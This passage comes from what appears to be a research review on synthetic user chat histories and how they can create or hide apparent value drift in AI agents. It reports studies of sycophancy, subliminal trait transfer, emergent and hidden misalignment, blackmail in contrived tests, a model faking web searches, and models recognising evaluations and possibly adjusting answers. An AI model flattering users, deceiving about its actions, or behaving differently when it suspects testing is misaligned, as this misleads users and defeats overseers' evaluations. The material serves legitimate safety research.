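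Even ideal personas only help to distinguish one user from another. A six-month history has a single user, whose persona should stay the same in all 180 conversations, so other seeds have to vary what happens to the user, how the user feels about it and how it turns out.

### Rewording the request

A much simpler change is to reword the prompt. In their reanalysis of the Hivemind study, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain request and five alternatives. Three of the alternatives asked for a creative metaphor, an original one that avoids clichés, and one inspired by an unexpected domain. The fourth began by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Each model answered every version 50 times per topic.

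All five rewordings increased the average diversity of the embeddings, both within each model and across all the answers together. With the poet prompt, the average distance between answers from all the models rose from 0.341 to 0.443. Answers to that prompt were about 26% shorter than those to the plain request, so extra length can't explain the gain. But the models' typical answers did not move further apart by the same measure, so giving two models the same reworded prompt may not make their outputs more distinct from each other.

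To find out whether the answers contained new ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label samples of answers to the plain request, the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid the usual answer. Among the answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 0.48 with the plain request to 0.34 with the poet prompt and 0.35 with the prompt to avoid the usual answer. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to about 4, an increase that was not statistically significant.

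The labels may have missed some new ideas, because an idea counted only if it appeared in at least ten of the 100 answers sampled for a topic. The share of answers that fitted no such idea rose from 0.20 to between 0.39 and 0.45, and it is unclear from this method whether those answers contain many rare ideas or just odd phrasing. The experiment also did not measure quality. For a synthetic history, asking for startling imagery would be a poor choice, since few people describe a leaking sink that way. Rewording the prompt that plans the events makes more sense, for example by asking for an outcome other than the one most models would choose.

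### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. The user asks the model for several responses at once, typically five, each with a probability, and tells it to sample from its full distribution or only from answers with a probability below 10%. Zhang and colleagues reason that asking for one story tends to produce the most typical story, while asking for a distribution tends to produce a typical spread of stories.

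The Verbalized Sampling paper illustrates the method with stories that begin "Without a goodbye". With an ordinary prompt, all three examples continue with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the examples are about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses at his turntables. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased embedding diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

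It is less clear how much the probabilities contribute. People rated the diversity of pairs of texts from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 with a request for a list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling, so the list accounted for nearly all the gain. For stories, the list had almost no effect (2.76, against 2.74 with an ordinary prompt), and Verbalized Sampling reached 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method performed about the same as asking for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers with a plain request and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with the probabilities.

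Zhang and colleagues also tested dialogue, which is closer to a synthetic history. One model played a person, and another tried to persuade that person to donate to charity. At each turn, the first model wrote several possible replies with probabilities, and software chose one. The simulated donations were closer to those of real people than with ordinary prompting, and some characters resisted or changed their minds. The model had a real participant's persona in both conditions, so the persona alone was not enough to produce realistic donations. The replies were still more complex than human ones.

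For a history, the researcher could ask for five ways the landlord might respond, along with their probabilities, and have software draw one. This should produce more refusals than letting the generator decide as it writes. But the stated probabilities may reflect how often something appears in text rather than how often it happens. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for US states, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a collection of web text. People may write online about bad landlords far more often than about landlords who fix the tap within a week.

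### Seeding with real records

Real records can supply details that a generator would not produce on its own. For their synthetic YouTube comments, Tripto and colleagues took the "aspects" from human comments on the same videos. They grouped short comments by tone and long ones by meaning, then summarized each group in a description for the generator. Each video had eight or nine aspects on average. They also matched the synthetic comments to the human ones in length. Diversity improved but remained below the human level.

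The same approach could work for a chat history. A researcher could take the tasks, message lengths and outcomes from a consenting person's chat log, change the identifying details, and have the generator write new messages to fit them. A few of the person's actual messages could serve as style examples, as in PersonaHub's WildChat version. The log can't then also serve as the comparison text, for the same reason that a fine-tuned generator's training data can't.

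Personas can also be built from real data. *Synthia* (2025) builds them from social media posts and reports that the resulting populations match real opinion distributions more closely than purely synthetic ones. *MatrAIx* (2026) draws some of its personas from biographies, reviews, surveys and reports that people agreed to share. These sources also have gaps, since many people seldom post or write reviews, and a review may reveal little about how its author talks to a chatbot.

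### Drawing events before writing

Another approach is to choose the content before the generator writes any prose. Researchers already build personas this way. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), software first draws an age, occupation, income and other traits from census data, so that each combination is as common as it is in the real population. A language model then turns the traits into a detailed character. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains 6 million synthetic people checked against US census distributions. *MatrAIx* also uses rules to exclude incompatible traits.

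*Persona Generators* (2026) also works in two stages, first choosing broad descriptions and then expanding them into personas. It is designed to cover the full range of possible users, including rare ones, rather than match real frequencies. This is useful for testing how well a product works for unusual people, but it would make rare events too common in a history meant to stand in for ordinary use.

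An event schedule applies the census method to one person's life. Census data don't include how often people ask for help with a spreadsheet, so the researcher has to count events in real chat logs, recording how often each kind of request begins, how many days pass before it returns and how it ends. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) similarly warns that the data available for building personas are too fragmented to reconstruct whole people.

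An ordinary program then draws the events. It is better not to leave this to a language model, given the assistant models' preference for the number 7 when asked for a random one. If a kind of event begins at random r times a month on average, the chance of at least one in a given month is:

P = 1 − e^(−r)

Suppose comparable users report a new household problem once every three months on average, so r is 1/3. Each month then has about a 28% chance of including a new problem, and about 14% of six-month histories will have none. Once a problem begins, the program draws the time until its next appearance from the gaps in the real logs, which preserves their uneven spacing.

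The result for one month might look like this. The events are invented for illustration.

| Thread | Days | What the schedule specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner ideas | 2, 5, 9, 17, 24 | On day 17 the user has lost the recipe from day 9 and asks for it again |
| Leak under the sink | 3, 4, 25 | No reply from the landlord by day 4; a repair in between; the leak returns on day 25 |
| Spreadsheet total | 5, 16 | The formula fails on day 5; the user tries again on day 16 and never mentions it after that |
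| Another word for "helpful" | 11 | The user gets one and leaves |
| Shortening an email to a manager | 10, 18, 30 | The same request each time, with a different email |

The month has 14 sessions on 13 days. The gap between active days averages 2.3 days, with a median of 1, so activity comes in bursts. Eight of the sessions are about dinner and email, and nothing important depends on them. The leak is the only thread that develops much, and it is still unresolved at the end of the month.

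For each session, the generator receives the relevant row, the user's fixed persona, a summary of earlier sessions in that thread, and a mood and message length also drawn from real logs. On day 4, the instructions might call for an irritated message of fewer than ten words, and the generator might write "still nothing from him. make it firmer". Because the schedule specifies that the landlord has not replied, the generator has less opportunity to make him give in.

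A model that tends strongly toward happy endings could still have the landlord apologize halfway through the session, and later sessions would then contradict the apology. The researcher should label the events in the finished text, compare them with the schedule and regenerate any session that departs from it. If this happens often, the generator is a poor choice for the task, even if its prose is good.

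None of these studies tested whether an event schedule makes a chat history more realistic. A schedule's quality also depends on the logs behind it, and it can miss connections that nobody counted, such as a user asking for quicker dinners during a bad week at work. It doesn't change the generator's style, so the messages about the leak may still be too polite unless the prompt also includes real examples. But it lets the researcher directly control how often events recur and how they end, which neither temperature nor a list of job titles can do.

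## How uniform histories can create apparent value drift

Researchers can carefully plan six months of generated conversations about dinners, spreadsheets and a leaking sink, none of which should change an assistant's values. The assistant's value scores may still change. It may pick up a tone from the conversations in its context. If it trains on them, it may absorb a feature they all share, or traits of the model that wrote them. If the researchers switch to a different generator halfway through, the scores may shift at that point because the style changed.

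### Unrelated conversations in the context

The most direct evidence on conditioning concerns sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students replace their usual chatbot with one running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. On average, each student made 90 requests, which came to about 34,000 tokens including the replies.

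The researchers then put each student's conversations into the context of five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and each ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o classified the replies, counting a reply as over-agreement if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. In a sample of 300 replies, its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

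For comparison, the models also answered with no context, with a memory profile that a model had distilled from the student's conversations, and with unrelated synthetic conversations. The synthetic conversations came from UltraChat, a collection of short ChatGPT-written exchanges about facts and writing tasks. The researchers joined random exchanges to match the length of the student's own conversations. They expected no effect because the exchanges contained nothing about any student.

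| Model | Over-agreement with no context | Change with unrelated synthetic chats | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

Jain and colleagues give the changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, because each reply either counts as over-agreement or doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4's over-agreement rate started at 36% and rose by 2 points with the students' chats and by 33 points with memory profiles. GPT 5.1's rate started at 41% and did not change significantly with either.

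Gemini's over-agreement rose by 12 points with real conversations and by 9 points with conversations that no student had ever had. Most of the change seems to have come from having a long chat in the context, whatever it was about. A researcher who tested only the real conversations might attribute the whole rise to two weeks with a particular person.

The figure for Llama is less reliable. The researchers excluded contexts that led the model to answer requests for advice with gibberish, which removed 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of the students' own. The 15-point rise is therefore based on about 17 contexts. Any context that made Llama's replies worse without turning them into gibberish would have stayed in the data.

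The large effects of memory profiles are relevant to any agent that keeps notes. However, the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the conversations. A synthetic history could make the effects worse, though this study did not test that. Simulated users tend to be too easily pleased, so an agent's notes on one might describe someone who always welcomes its advice, and the agent might then be slow to criticize.

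Students rated how closely two models' explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views, with and without their conversations in the context. Including the conversations did not significantly change the average rating, except when a model had correctly inferred the student's politics, in which case it rose. Yet the explanations with and without the conversations received different ratings in 48% of pairs. Some of this difference is probably ordinary variation between sampled answers, which researchers could mistake for drift if they ask each question only once.

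These results don't show that uniformity causes over-agreement, because the study varied where the context came from, not how uniform it was. The UltraChat conversations differed from the students' in subject, length of exchange and authorship, and may have been either more uniform or less. The contexts also contained tens of thousands more tokens than the empty context they were compared with, so length alone could explain part of the rise. All five models date from 2025, and the newest was the one whose behavior barely changed when it was given the students' conversations.

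Still, uniformity could plausibly add to the effect. A language model continues the patterns in its context, so 180 replies that all end in reassurance serve as examples of how to end the next one. When the researcher then asks "Was I wrong?", the model may reassure again. That would raise its over-agreement score even if its answers about right and wrong in a fresh conversation would be unchanged. This is an inference from how the models work, and the size of any such effect is unknown.

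### A feature that every training text shares

Fine-tuning provides better evidence about uniformity itself, though not about values. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models trained on deliberately narrow material. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on bad advice, such as risky investments, and six on a guessing game with a secret word. One had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

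As a model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Minder and colleagues ran each model, before and after its narrow training, on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to that training. They then averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

d(j) = average of (activations after training − activations before training) at token j

This difference nearly always contained recognizable traces of the training material, even when the text was about something else. That should not happen if training on cakes, for example, affected only how a model handles cakes. When the researchers used one technique to translate the difference into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training material, depending on the model. They also amplified the difference and added it to the activations while the model wrote. When they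 did this with the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

To check that they weren't reading too much into these traces, the researchers gave them to an investigating agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify what each model had trained on. With the traces and up to five test prompts, the agent identified the broad aim for 91% of the models. An agent without the traces did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

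Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training text shares some feature, the model can reduce its loss by representing that feature all the time, without learning when it applies. To test this, they reset the activations' component along the shared direction to its value before training. The models became worse at predicting their narrow training texts. Two of the three became better at predicting unrelated text, as expected if the bias were overfitting. The result for the third, a small Gemma model, was unclear because replacing its activations in almost any direction did some harm.

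The conversations in a synthetic history might all include a grateful user or end with the problem solved. A subject agent trained on 180 such conversations could come to expect gratitude and easy solutions even in a moral dilemma. It might then rate a risky choice as safer because things usually turn out well in its training text.

The effect of uniform histories may well be weaker than the effect in these experiments. The false-fact models trained on tens of thousands of documents about a single topic, and reducing the number of documents weakened the traces. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none, and training on a broader specialist field fell in between. A history that moves between recipes, rent and spreadsheets covers more subjects than a set of documents about cake, even if its plots are monotonous. It is also uncertain how much the bias affects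 what a model says when nobody amplifies it, since the study measured activations, not value scores.

Mixing general web text into the 40,000 narrow documents made the traces much fainter, even with only 4,000 web documents (a ratio of 1 to 0.1). With 80,000, steering a model with the remaining traces produced text hardly closer to the training documents than its normal output. But the models also learned the intended facts less well. A small Llama model lost its traces almost completely at the lowest ratio and also absorbed noticeably less of the false material. This complicates a value study, because text that dilutes the uniform style may also dilute the experience the researcher wants to study.

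### Traits inherited from the generator

A generator can also pass on traits that appear nowhere in its text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts their experiment. Cloud's group told one copy of a model (the teacher) that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy (the student) on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

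Gisler and colleagues tried the same with ordinary sentences. They instructed a teacher model, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and had it reword 1,000 statements on subjects such as microscopes. A second model checked that each new version kept the original meaning. When the teacher was told to love dolphins, students trained on its rewordings favoured dolphins 19.1 points more than students whose teacher had no such instructions. The gain for eagles was 11.1 points. Gains for three other animals were under 4 points, and one of these was not statistically significant. The gain for dolphins was still 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins.

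So removing every sentence about the trait may not be enough. The effect also isn't confined to favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a tendency to hack in an agent's working environment, though success depended on the exact set-up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student can also acquire a trait similar to the original rather than the same one. That experiment used colour preferences, so it's unclear whether, for example, a generator's caution about money could turn into caution about people.

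#### When the models share a base

In the original account of subliminal learning, the teacher and student had to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that started out identical can imitate those numbers most easily by shifting in the same direction, which also gives it the love of owls. A different model represents things differently, so the same numbers should not push it toward owls. Blank and colleagues found no transfer from an OLMo model to a Qwen model, or from the Qwen model to the OLMo model.

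The requirement that teacher and student share a base model is looser than it first seemed. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between different base models. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen teacher was instructed to identify as one of five other models. A Gemma student trained on the teacher's filtered output ranked the assigned identity first in all five cases. The paper also warns that text from a source model with no special instructions can shift a student's behaviour, and synthetic histories usually come from such models.

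The choice of fine-tuning method can affect whether a trait appears. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits weight changes to a small number of directions. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student with the tightest restriction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change freely. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had argued that the effect depends on LoRA, but Feng and colleagues also got strong transfer without LoRA when they used 500,000 sequences. Two laboratories could therefore fine-tune the same agent on the same history with different methods and report different amounts of drift.

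Persona seeding adds a risk that none of these studies tested. In most of the experiments, the teacher's trait comes from an instruction placed before its task, and a persona is the same kind of instruction. If the generator and the subject agent are copies of one model, and the persona is a tenant who distrusts authority, even the tenant's messages about recipes might carry a trace of that distrust. The risk should be greatest if the agent trains on the user's messages as well as the assistant's replies. These findings all come from fine-tuning, so they are not evidence that a history placed in the agent's context would have the same effect.

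#### When the models differ

Using a generator from another family weakens subliminal learning, but ordinary text can still transfer a disposition. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B with opposite attitudes to risk. One tended to accept harm to people to achieve its objective, and the other tended to avoid it. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, none of which was about safety. The researchers kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could solve.

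Smaller student models with different bases were each trained on one of the two sets of answers. They were then tested on cases where an agent must choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. An IBM Granite student avoided harm in 51.5% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the other. For a small Qwen student from an earlier generation, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. A history containing only correct science answers could thus shift a value score by more than 20 percentage points, depending on which model wrote it.

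Part of the signal was in the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold". When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap between students fell by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Excluding the same number of random positions did not reduce the gap. A researcher reading the answers would probably not notice such differences, and the diversity measures described earlier would not detect them.

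The researchers made these teachers' attitudes unusually opposed, so two commercial assistants would probably differ less in their effects. Transfer from a pair of Mistral teachers was also weaker, and the Granite student showed little of it. The students' scores on two standard tests of refusing harmful requests did not consistently follow their teachers' attitudes, so a value study that used only those tests would have missed the shift.

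Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found something similar with a mood. Google's Gemma 3 becomes unusually despondent when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. Conmy fine-tuned a Qwen base model on Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, after removing every example in which a judge detected any negative emotion. The student still expressed more distress than one trained on Llama's answers. The effect was small, averaging 0.68 on a scale of 0 to 10, and a stricter filter reduced it only to 0.63. Because Conmy had not trained Gemma to be despondent, the result is closer to what might happen with an off-the-shelf generator.

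The first report of this kind of inheritance, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, was about Google's Gemini. It traces two of Gemini's odd behaviours, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote Gemini's fine-tuning text.

The evidence for this route is stronger than for the others. Several groups have found that which model generated the text can affect a student's measured preferences or choices, even when the subject matter is harmless. But these findings concern the text's source rather than its uniformity, since a varied history can also carry its generator's traits.

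### Experiments that come close to isolating uniformity

To show that uniformity creates apparent drift, an experiment would have to vary only how uniform a history is and then measure values. None of these studies did that. Three came close in different ways, but their results don't all agree.

Feng and colleagues trained some student models on the same 10,000 number sequences 40 times and others on 25,800 different sequences twice, with all sequences coming from the same teacher. Except under the tightest LoRA restrictions, the students with more repetition acquired much less of the teacher's preference for cats, even though they trained for longer. According to the researchers, a student can memorize a small set, while a larger one makes it easier to learn whatever produced all the sequences, including the bias.

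This comes close to varying only homogeneity, but lists of numbers have no plots or moods, and exact copies are an extreme form of sameness. If the finding extends to conversations, adding more varied sessions from one generator could lead the subject agent to inherit more of that generator's traits. Minder and colleagues' mixing experiment suggests the opposite for features that every text shares, because traces of those features faded as the texts became less alike. However, the added text came from the web, so it changed the source and amount of text as well as its uniformity. The experiment also measured activations and belief in false facts rather than value scores.

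In their comparison of fine-tuning data from one model, four models and people, Schaffelder and Gatt also measured self-preference, meaning how much more highly a model rates its own news summaries than those of others. The score is a difference between two average ratings:

self-preference = rating of its own summaries − rating of others' summaries

The small Llama scored 0.258 before fine-tuning. Its score fell to 0.193 after fine-tuning on data from one model, 0.159 on data from four models and −0.013 on human data. Favouritism was therefore lower when the sources were more varied. But the human answers were also about a third as long as the models', and the earlier caveat about mixing styles and safety training applies too.

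Experiments have not yet shown that uniformity causes the apparent drift seen after a uniform history. The length of the history, the generator's traits and the fine-tuning method are all better-supported explanations.

### When the generator changes partway through

The generator's influence on the subject agent could change if another model takes over partway through the history, as in the earlier example where one model wrote January to March and another wrote April to June. None of these studies tested this on a long history, so what follows is inferred from their results.

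Suppose the two models, A and B, each write 30 conversations a month, none of which contain anything relevant to the agent's values. The agent would score 60 on a value test after reading only A's text and 70 after reading only B's. After reading a mixture, it would score the average of 60 and 70, weighted by each model's share of the text. The agent keeps the whole history in its context and takes the test at the end of each month.

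| Test at the end of | Share of text by model B | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0% | 60 |
| April | 25% | 62.5 |
| May | 40% | 64 |
| June | 50% | 65 |

The generator changed overnight, but the score rises gradually and begins to level off, as it might if the agent were slowly adapting to its user. If the user had also lost a job in April, the researcher would have a convincing but wrong explanation for the change. The real relationship is probably less neat, since recent text may count for more than older text.

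Fine-tuning in date order would probably speed up the change. Minder and colleagues found that brief, narrow training left readable traces even in models that had already been through chat training, so April's text could quickly outweigh earlier text. The agent might also pick up the new generator's grammar. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), student models reproduced their own teacher's typical part-of-speech sequences more than those of other models. A judge that scores open-ended answers for warmth or firmness could then record a change in values when only the phrasing had changed.

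Changing the author of even a small part of the training text may be enough to prevent most of the apparent drift. In another of Conmy's experiments, an NVIDIA model's rate of blackmail in a contrived office scenario rose from about 5% to 26% after training on 20,000 answers by a newer Gemma model. Deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play had no effect, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts, about 4% of the text, with a Qwen model's answers cut the rate to 8.7%. These prompts were the most similar to the test, though, so replacing the same number of answers to unrelated prompts, such as recipe requests, might make no difference.

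Seams can arise without anyone deciding to switch models. A company may update an assistant while keeping its name, or a researcher may tighten a filter when too many sessions contain errors. Attempts to make a history less uniform can also cause seams. For example, a researcher may notice after 90 conversations that the user is too polite, and correct the prompt for the remaining 90. The second half is more realistic, but the user turns curt in April for no reason in the story, and the assistant's scores may change in response. It is better to regenerate the first half with the corrected prompt as well.

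Having one model rewrite everything in a single style is a less reliable fix. When Tang and Yen had other models rewrite their teachers' answers, the difference between the students persisted, and the rewriting sometimes introduced another shift.

If a switch is unavoidable, for instance because the company is withdrawing the first model, the researcher needs to compare the two generators while both are still available. Both can write the same month from the same event schedule, and two copies of the subject agent that have the same first three months of history can each receive one version. If their scores differ by 6 points, the switch alone could explain a 5-point change when the generator changes in the real history, so that change is not evidence that the agent's values drifted. If the scores are nearly the same over several repetitions, the switch is a less likely explanation for any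 large change that follows it.

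## How uniform histories can hide value drift

A uniform history could hide value drift in three ways. The history may lack the events that would have changed the agent's values in real use. It may be too repetitive to teach the agent anything that carries over to the value test. Or the agent may detect that it is being tested and answer accordingly. Experiments support parts of each explanation, but none has compared a uniform history with real use and found that the uniform one hid a change, so that step remains an inference in all three.

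### Events that rarely happen

Conflict, unfairness, pressure and boredom could plausibly change how an assistant treats people. A user may blame it for the user's own mistake, demand that it bend a rule before a deadline, or send it sixty nearly identical spreadsheets. Generated text tends to omit or soften such situations. Simulated users complain too little, and the synthetic speakers that Lee and colleagues examined stayed mostly positive even when discussing bad news.

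Suppose that 2% of real sessions contain an event that could affect the agent's values, such as an unfair accusation, and that the generator writes such events only 0.2% of the time. If each session is independent, the chance that a history of n sessions contains no such event is:

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of sessions with the event. For 500 synthetic sessions, this gives 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%.

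| In 500 sessions | Real use (2%) | Synthetic history (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of events | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of no events | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| Chance of at least five events | 97% | 0.4% |

The last row matters if one accusation has no effect but a series of them does. In that case, almost every real user's log would contain enough accusations to change the agent, but almost no synthetic history would. Shorter synthetic histories are even less likely to include accusations. With 180 sessions, 70% would contain none, and a history would need about 1,500 sessions to have a 95% chance of including one.

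Real events affect one another, so a quarrel with a landlord can make the rest of the month worse. If the average number of events per history stays the same, this clustering leaves more histories with no events and a few with many. Those few may be the ones in which an agent's values would change, so a generator that spreads rare conflicts evenly across histories could fail to produce that change even if it got the overall rate right.

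Counting events doesn't show whether the generator has softened them. A session where the user accuses the assistant of lying, then apologises two messages later, would get the same label as one where the user stays angry for a week. So the researcher also needs to record how severe each event is and how long it lasts.

A uniform history for an agent that uses software tools may leave out technical faults. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release by having it write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. They note that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour. A synthetic history in which every search and file edit works would never expose the agent to such failures.

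Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error shows how much a simulation can miss even when real people wrote the messages. Some GPT-5 models repeatedly used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched the web. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

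The shortage of unpleasant events in generated text is well documented, and the arithmetic follows from it. There is much less evidence that those events change an agent's values. Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after a run of ordinary software tasks, so drift doesn't always require dramatic events.

### Too little variety to generalise from

The main evidence on the effect of variety in training data comes from work on emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning that Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on fewer distinct examples misbehaved less in such conversations. By analogy, an agent that trains on 180 versions of one landlord dispute might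 carry less of what it learns into other situations than an agent that trains on 180 different disputes.

*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern in safety training. The researchers kept the number of training samples fixed but replaced some of the distinct prompts with copies of the others, split into different tokens. Every reduction in distinct prompts left the model more vulnerable, both on new prompts of the same kind and on WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get around safety training. The retokenized copies did not substitute for prompts with new content. Rewording one plot 180 times may not substitute for new content either, although a paraphrase changes more than how a text is split into tokens.

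The share of relevant examples matters too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples while varying how many were bad. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code had to make up 75%. When only 5% of the examples were bad, an internal feature associated with morally questionable characters became more active, while the behavioural test still gave a score of zero. A value score can therefore stay flat while the model changes internally, and this could easily happen with a history that has triggering events in 2% of its sessions.

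Pleasant sessions might also undo the effect of unpleasant ones. In the same study, about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that good examples on almost any subject had this effect. If a generator follows every quarrel with an apology and a month of sessions about recipes, an agent trained on the history in date order might score the same on the final test as it did at the start.

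#### Changes that appear only in familiar settings

Later good examples may hide a change without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

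They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the prompt also included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training examples, 25% of answers were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 2.1% and 43.3%. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code did not remove the hidden behaviour either.

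Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the original model's activations for each test prompt with its average activations for the training prompts. The further a test prompt was from that average, the less misaligned the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Rewriting the training examples in another format without changing their content, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

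The kind of request may matter more than its subject. Askin and colleagues trained models on bad answers in medicine, finance and sport, with tasks that included giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject with the same task than to a new task on the same subject. A history that moves between rent, recipes and spreadsheets may therefore be narrower than it looks if the user is always asking for advice. A change learned from it might not appear when the agent acts on its own, such as when it decides whether to delete a file.

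These results suggest that a value test should include some questions that resemble the history, because a questionnaire in a completely different style could miss a change tied to the history's setting. But the model's answers to those questions are also the most likely to pick up the history's tone, which is one cause of apparent drift.

#### How far this applies to agent histories

Uniform training data can still cause broad change. Betley and colleagues trained models on thousands of insecure programs, all the same kind of text, yet the effects spread to medicine and politics. The result on distinct examples suggests only that using fewer of them weakens this spread. *Narrow Finetuning*, the source of the activation traces described earlier, also links semantically uniform data to strong internal biases, so a uniform history could both weaken a real change and add an artefact.

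The examples were also much more extreme than a synthetic history. In most of these experiments, the model learned to produce bad answers itself, whereas in a history the user usually behaves badly and the assistant's replies stay helpful. Learning to write insecure code may be quite different from reading that a user was rude. All the experiments used fine-tuning, so they provide no direct evidence about an agent that reads a history in its context.

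The choice of model and the length of training can also produce a null result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the task. A researcher who briefly trains a small model on a uniform history and finds no drift therefore can't tell whether the history's lack of variety was the reason.

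### Recognising the history as a test

A real user's history has typos, abandoned plans and dull days. If a history has none of these, the agent may infer that researchers wrote it for a purpose. An agent whose values had changed might then give the answers it thinks the researchers want, so its score would stay the same.

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of cases the model considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. AISI discusses such findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网's news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The 96% figure doesn't show what prompted the thought, so it isn't evidence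 that uniform text lets a model recognize a test.

It also doesn't show how often the thought affected what the model did. Anthropic's own audit, described in cheema's (2026) *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, comes closer to answering that. An AI judge found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction, both of which a value study needs.

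#### Does more realistic material help?

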